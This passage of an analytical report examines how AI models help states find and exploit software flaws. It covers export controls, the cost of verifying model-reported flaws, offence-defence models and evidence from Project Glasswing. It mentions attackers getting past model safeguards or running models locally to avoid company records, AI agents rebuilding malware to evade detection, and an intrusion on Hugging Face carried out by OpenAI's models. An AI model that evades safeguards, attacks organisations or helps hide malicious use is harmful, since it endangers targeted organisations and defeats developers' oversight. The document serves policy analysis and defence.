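The last row of the table matters most for China's own services. Moonshot could publish that score only because it had trained the more dangerous version. Outsiders don't know whether Moonshot kept a copy, but if it did, the Chinese government could ask the company for it.

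### A developer at home

An intelligence service that works with a domestic developer may get a model before the public does, without the safeguards and with help from the developer's engineers. The clearest case on record is the NSA, which has used Mythos, reportedly with Anthropic's engineers on site. In June, Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

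A developer can also refuse its government, as Anthropic did over military use of its models. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic heavily by designating it a supply-chain risk, but Anthropic could refuse publicly and challenge the designation in court. A Chinese developer would probably find both harder, judging by Alibaba's suspension over the Log4j flaw.

There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has given the intelligence services an unrestricted model, or that those services have demanded one. Draft export rules published on 16 October 2026 give some sign of what officials consider sensitive. They would bar companies from exporting AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Officials would have little reason to include such agents unless they expected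 Chinese companies to build them, though an agent for national defence might only manage supplies.

The draft would also ban exports of AI that generates malicious code but only restrict exports of AI that finds flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Treating flaw-finding tools more leniently makes commercial sense, since defenders buy them. Neither limit would apply to technology already public through open-source releases, so foreign services could still download the open-weight models available today.

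Russian, North Korean and Iranian services might not always have new models to download. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July Chinese officials discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. It also reports that Chinese companies are trying to develop their own versions of Mythos. If China kept those at home, its own services would lose nothing. The other three countries' services would keep the models they had already downloaded but fall further behind each year. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about small countries that rely on open-weight models for their defence, finding that the supply of these models is more exposed to politics than people commonly assume.

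### Time for defenders or a burden on allies

Supporters of restrictions can point to the months that defenders gained before GLM-5.3, and to state-linked hackers who had to work with weaker models. The best open-weight models also still trail the best closed ones. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy range, and no open-weight model is known to have done so. A service without a cooperative developer can't yet get that ability by downloading a model. If it uses an ordinary account, it has to get past the safeguards, and it leaves a record that the company can read.

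Investigators could lose that record if tighter restrictions pushed groups such as GTG-1002 to run models on their own computers. The groups might hack less well that way, but investigators would probably learn much less about them.

Critics reply that capable states get around the limits, while allies and defenders can't. Z.ai made this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai had a product to promote, but a recent example supports its argument. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to defend itself against the intrusion by OpenAI's models. Access was also uneven within the American government, where CISA got full access to Mythos Preview well after the NSA did.

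Both sides are partly right because they have different states in mind. Restrictions by American companies can do little to hold back the United States, which gets the models first, and will probably delay China by months at most. They matter more for Russia, North Korea and Iran, and for contractors and student groups that have no model developer supporting them. Restrictions also do more to protect the hardest targets than easier ones, such as the shipping company's file-sharing application. If a model from last spring can find flaws in that application, keeping attackers six months behind won't protect it.

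A controlled comparison would help most to show how much limits on access hold states back. AISI or CAISI could give the same unfamiliar applications to three similar teams of experienced hackers. One team would use a closed model with its safeguards on, another the best open-weight model, and the third the closed model without safeguards. Restrictions would be achieving very little if the open-weight team produced nearly as many working exploits as the team without safeguards, but they would justify a good deal of inconvenience if it produced a quarter as many.

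Evidence from real attacks would take longer to arrive and be harder to interpret. Investigators who find an attacker's server can often see which model it used. If state-linked groups were found using open-weight models soon after companies closed their accounts, and broke into as many organisations as before, that would support the critics, while a drop in successful break-ins would support the restrictions. The timing of zero-days could also help. If restrictions work, attackers' use of zero-days should rise after the release of a strong open-weight model, but not after a release limited to vetted users. Google's count did jump in August 2026, but Z.ai did not publish GLM-5.3's weights until around the end of that month, so that model can hardly explain the rise.

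## How much AI adds for a state: the main arguments

A state that loses access to a model loses only the uplift the model provided. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, and a state can gain a lot on one of these and little on another. Uplift can also be measured as a multiple or as an amount. A group that goes from one successful break-in a year to five has improved fivefold. A state that goes from 200 to 400 has only doubled its output, but it has gained 200 break-ins a year, compared with the group's four. People who disagree about who gains most from AI often use different measures.

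### Weaker states and small groups

One view is that weak attackers gain the most, because a model lets them do things they couldn't do before, while it only saves time for attackers who are already capable.

Anthropic argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals. It reports that a hacktivist, unconnected criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work for a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

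Criminals who want money can take whatever they find. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that an AI attacker doesn't have to be an expert, because attempts cost so little that even a low success rate is profitable. But they assume an attacker who wants money from a large population of victims, and they explicitly exclude state capabilities, so their argument doesn't cover an intelligence service that wants one company's contracts.

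A weaker state may also be able to buy attack tools that it cannot build. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that in 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered five to seven million dollars for an iPhone zero-day and three to five million for one in WhatsApp or iMessage. The paper stresses that these prices are for exclusive, working tools, not for the flaws alone. A government that can pay for a finished spying service will gain little from a model until the model can match that service. AI therefore probably adds the most for states and groups that cannot afford to buy, or that vendors refuse to supply. North Korea, which has stolen exploits from researchers, is a more likely example than a rich government with a spyware contract.

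### Strong services

The opposing view is that a flaw is only a small part of what a service needs, and that strong services already have the rest. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated that it would cost an American military programme roughly 125 to 375 million dollars over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. They divided a cyber weapon into an exploit, an implant that keeps the access the exploit gained, and a payload that does the intended job.

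These figures are rough. Tierney and colleagues took exploit costs from publicly advertised prices. After talking to the programme office, they assumed that an implant takes at least four times the resources of an exploit, and a payload three-quarters of the resources of an exploit. On those ratios, the exploit accounts for about 17 per cent of the combined cost of one exploit, one implant and one payload. If AI made exploits free, the total would fall by about a sixth, or by more if AI also made implants and payloads cheaper.

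A strong service already has implants, payloads, servers to hide behind and analysts who know which machine holds the files, so it can put a new exploit to use quickly. It also keeps losing exploits to software updates. Tierney and colleagues found that makers issue minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, and any update may remove the flaw that a weapon depends on. When they assumed complex weapons with very short lives, their estimate rose to about 625 million dollars. A model that could replace a lost exploit within a day would be very valuable to such a service.

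Work by Zhuo and colleagues also supports this view in one respect, although it is about criminals. Building an exploit has a high fixed cost, so attackers have concentrated on widely used software. Agents make it worthwhile to search obscure programs too. That helps an intelligence service with a list of valuable targets, because it might want an exploit for a program that only 50 organisations in the world use.

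AI can take over some of the other work too. GTG-20006's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products recognised it. It is harder for a model to supply knowledge of the target, or to replace people who can tell real results from invented ones, as GTG-1002's operators had to. Such people matter more when the model is wrong more often.

### What checking costs

Every number in this example is fictional. Suppose a model gives a service 200 reports of flaws in programs that the shipping company might use. Only 10 per cent of the reported flaws are real (20), a quarter of those are exploitable (5), and half of the exploitable ones are in software that the company runs (2.5). A specialist needs two hours to check each report, or 400 hours in total, which works out at 160 hours for each flaw the service can use.

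If 50 per cent of the reports are real, the same 400 hours yield 12.5 usable flaws at 32 hours each. The cost of a usable flaw is:

hours per report ÷ (share real × share exploitable × share present at the target)

The number of reports does not affect the hours needed per usable flaw. If the less reliable model produced 2,000 reports, the service could get 25 usable flaws, but this would take 4,000 hours, still 160 hours per flaw. A service with few specialists would gain nothing from the extra reports because nobody would have time to read them.

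Automated checking changes the result. Suppose a program tests each report on a copy of the software, keeps every report of a real flaw and discards nine in ten of the false reports.

| Share of reports that are real | Automated check | Reports for people to check | Usable flaws | Hours per usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | 200 | 2.5 | 160 |
| 50% | no | 200 | 12.5 | 32 |
| 10% | yes | 38 | 2.5 | 30 |
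| 50% | yes | 110 | 12.5 | 18 |

With the automated check, the unreliable model takes about as long per usable flaw as the reliable one does without it, although the reliable model still finds five times as many. In practice, the check would also make mistakes, especially with flaws that do not crash the program. If it rejected half of the real flaws, the unreliable model would yield only 1.25 usable ones, at 45 hours each.

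Pesoli and colleagues apply similar accounting to defenders, and their best data come from Firefox. Anthropic says all 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 reported to Mozilla were real, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 that became accepted vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. The share of "real" reports is therefore 100 or about 20 per cent, depending on whether it includes bugs that don't threaten security. They calculate that checking the reports would cost between 5,600 and 56,000 dollars if each took an expert half an hour to two hours. A state could easily afford that, but it might not have the experts to do the checking.

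In the fictional example, both sides of the argument about weak and strong services can be right. If each usable flaw takes 160 hours to confirm, a service with one full-time specialist confirms about one every four weeks, and a service with 50 confirms about 50. Cutting the time to 32 hours raises both totals fivefold, to about five and 250. The large service gains 200 flaws and the small one gains four, but the small service may value its gain more because the large one probably had enough already.

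The example stops before the attack starts, so it leaves out the risk that noisy agents like those in the Cairn campaign will alert the company. It also counts all flaws as equally valuable, though one in the application that holds the contracts may be worth more than all the rest.

Multiplying the shares assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. Models probably find flaws most easily in neglected programs, which a well-run company may not use. If only a tenth of the exploitable flaws were in the company's software, the less reliable model would yield half a usable flaw, or one per 800 hours. Finally, a rival service or the software's maker may find the same flaw before the service uses it.

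### Break-ins that need no new flaw

Sceptics object that a shortage of flaws never held most attackers back. Pesoli and colleagues collect two sets of figures from 2025 on how intruders first got in.

| First way in | Verizon, share of breaches | Mandiant, share of its investigations where it knew the way in |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or abused passwords | 22% | 16% |
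| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

Exploits rank near the top in both, but they include exploits for flaws that were already public. Pesoli and colleagues also cite VulnCheck, which found evidence that attackers first used 884 flaws in 2025. They used about 29 per cent of these on or before the day the flaw became public.

Pesoli and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the reliable way in that takes the fewest resources, so a new zero-day adds little where phishing works, as it did for GTG-20006.

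This argument is a good reason not to equate easier flaw-finding with more spying, but it is weak evidence against the broader claim that AI helps states attack, because AI also makes phishing and attacks on known flaws easier. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI has so far mainly sped up or scaled up existing methods of attack, and its effect on how often attacks happen is still unknown.

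The breach figures also mostly cover attacks by criminals on ordinary companies. Pesoli and colleagues warn that attackers often use the best exploits against targets that never appear in such statistics. A ministry that trains its staff, requires hardware keys for every login and installs updates within a day has blocked the easier ways in. An unknown flaw may then be the only way left, so a model that finds one would help an attacker a great deal.

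### When both sides search harder

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A software maker has the source code, can search it for flaws before releasing the product, and can make an exploit useless by fixing the flaw it relies on.

Researchers use "offence–defence balance" to mean the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings, including spending, damage and the incentive to attack, and concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful. The narrower question that matters to an intelligence service is whether better searching by both sides leaves it with more or fewer flaws to use.

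Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a simple model of how many zero-days an attacker will have. A defender's software contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so it can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* zero-days.

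The table applies the formula to software with 100 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. The last column changes only that assumption, so that defenders fix just one in eight of the flaws they find. By November, maintainers had fixed about that share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

| Flaws each side finds | Left for the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Left for the attacker if defenders fix one in eight |
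|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In the original model, when both sides get better at searching, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of the flaws, and the defender benefits after that. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones. When the defender finds nearly all of them, few are left for the attacker to find alone. But if defenders fix fewer than half of the flaws they find, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

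The one-in-eight figure was taken while work was still in progress and comes mainly from projects that depend on volunteers, so it is too pessimistic for a company like Microsoft. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little programming skill now use AI to write software that ends up in companies' systems, which presumably adds flaws quickly.

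A different assumption makes the model too favourable to attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by human researchers, and they show that such overlap helps the defender. A state that runs a popular open-weight model on a popular program may well find flaws that the program's maker has already found with the same model. For this reason, they judge the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. If defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared, the long-term effect would clearly favour defence.

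Recent replies question whether defenders will keep up. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that the optimistic result requires organisations to invest in defence. If attackers invest and an organisation does nothing, the attackers gain. That situation describes many small companies and local governments better than a theory in which both sides improve together.

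*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue waiting for repair and assumes that the more attackers an unfixed flaw has, the more it attracts. In a numerical example, AI improves attack and defence by the same factor. Repair becomes fast enough, but the growth in attackers outpaces discovery, so equal improvement is not always enough for defenders. The assumption about attackers fits a public flaw that criminals rush to exploit much better than a secret one kept by a single service.

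For a secret flaw, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) is more relevant. It describes a race to find a flaw between an attacker and a defender who has already chosen how much to spend. If the attacker would find the flaw at an average rate of *x* and the defender at a rate of *y*, the attacker wins with probability *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*). If AI doubles both rates, the attacker's chance of winning stays the same, but the race takes half as long on average.

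The defender's spending may also discourage the attacker from looking for flaws, since an exploit may not be worth pursuing if the defender is likely to find the flaw first. This is more plausible when a service has to pay a team for a year than when each search costs it 50 dollars.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

The best evidence on how often defenders happen to find a flaw that an attacker is holding predates language models. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents RAND's analysis of 207 exploits, and the flaws they used, that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*, in Dark Reading, reports that many of the group's members had worked for states and that the group had supplied exploits to states. This makes its collection an unusually good proxy for an intelligence service's stockpile.

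The exploits and the flaws they used lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming publicly known. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Other people independently found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

If defenders each year find only 5.7 per cent of the flaws a service holds, fixing whatever they happen to find does little to disarm it. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws. RAND compared a private stock with public knowledge, so its figure does not show how often two services hold the same flaw. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises a study of more than 2,600 flaws, which found that different people discover the same flaw more often than the 1 to 9 per cent reported in earlier work.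 RAND's yearly figure is within that earlier range, so the rate was in dispute even before AI.

AI should raise the rate at which others discover a state's secret flaws, because many more people can now search the same code thoroughly. At RAND's rate, an intelligence service holding ten such flaws would lose about one every two years. If the rate rose to 20 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would lose two a year. That would hurt a service that had bought its flaws from brokers more than one that could quickly find replacements. It would also hurt services that save flaws for later more than criminals, who use a flaw as soon as they have it.

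AI may also let attackers stockpile more flaws. Ablon advised attackers to regularly recheck flaws they had judged unexploitable, and PHP2Shell suggests that doing so is now worthwhile.

### What defenders did with a head start

Project Glasswing allows a rough test of whether defenders can find flaws before attackers do. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese companies, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, whereas in Anthropic's open-source search, flaws were found faster than they could be fixed. But Mosk could measure only disclosed flaws, and Glasswing's partners had found many more that were not yet disclosed.

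The share of the companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent, because the companies had disclosed many additional flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large non-Chinese companies, so the lower share does not clearly show a success for defence.

The number of zero-days in use had not fallen by September, as it should if defenders were finding attackers' zero-days first. Mosk expects a delay, because attackers had probably developed most of those zero-days before Glasswing began. The companies together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year. The data include only attacks that somebody detected and made public.

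In at least one reported case, AI found a flaw that only attackers knew about, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Google's AI tool Big Sleep found the critical flaw in July 2025 in SQLite, a widely used database program. The account comes from Google itself, and one case doesn't show how often defenders fix such flaws before attackers exploit them.

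Some of the benefit reached companies without access to Mythos. Mosk found that outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, moved away from code that the owners were now searching with Mythos. A researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. The estimates are imprecise, and part of the fall may continue an earlier trend.

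Chinese and Russian companies could not use Mythos at all, so whether AI favoured the attacker or the defender could depend on which state was attacking. In the summer of 2026, the NSA could have searched Huawei's products with a stronger model than Huawei had. A Chinese service searching Microsoft's products would have had a weaker model than the one Microsoft had already used on them. No public evidence shows that either service did this. The gap narrowed around the end of August, when the release of GLM-5.3's weights gave Chinese companies and services a model much closer to Mythos Preview.
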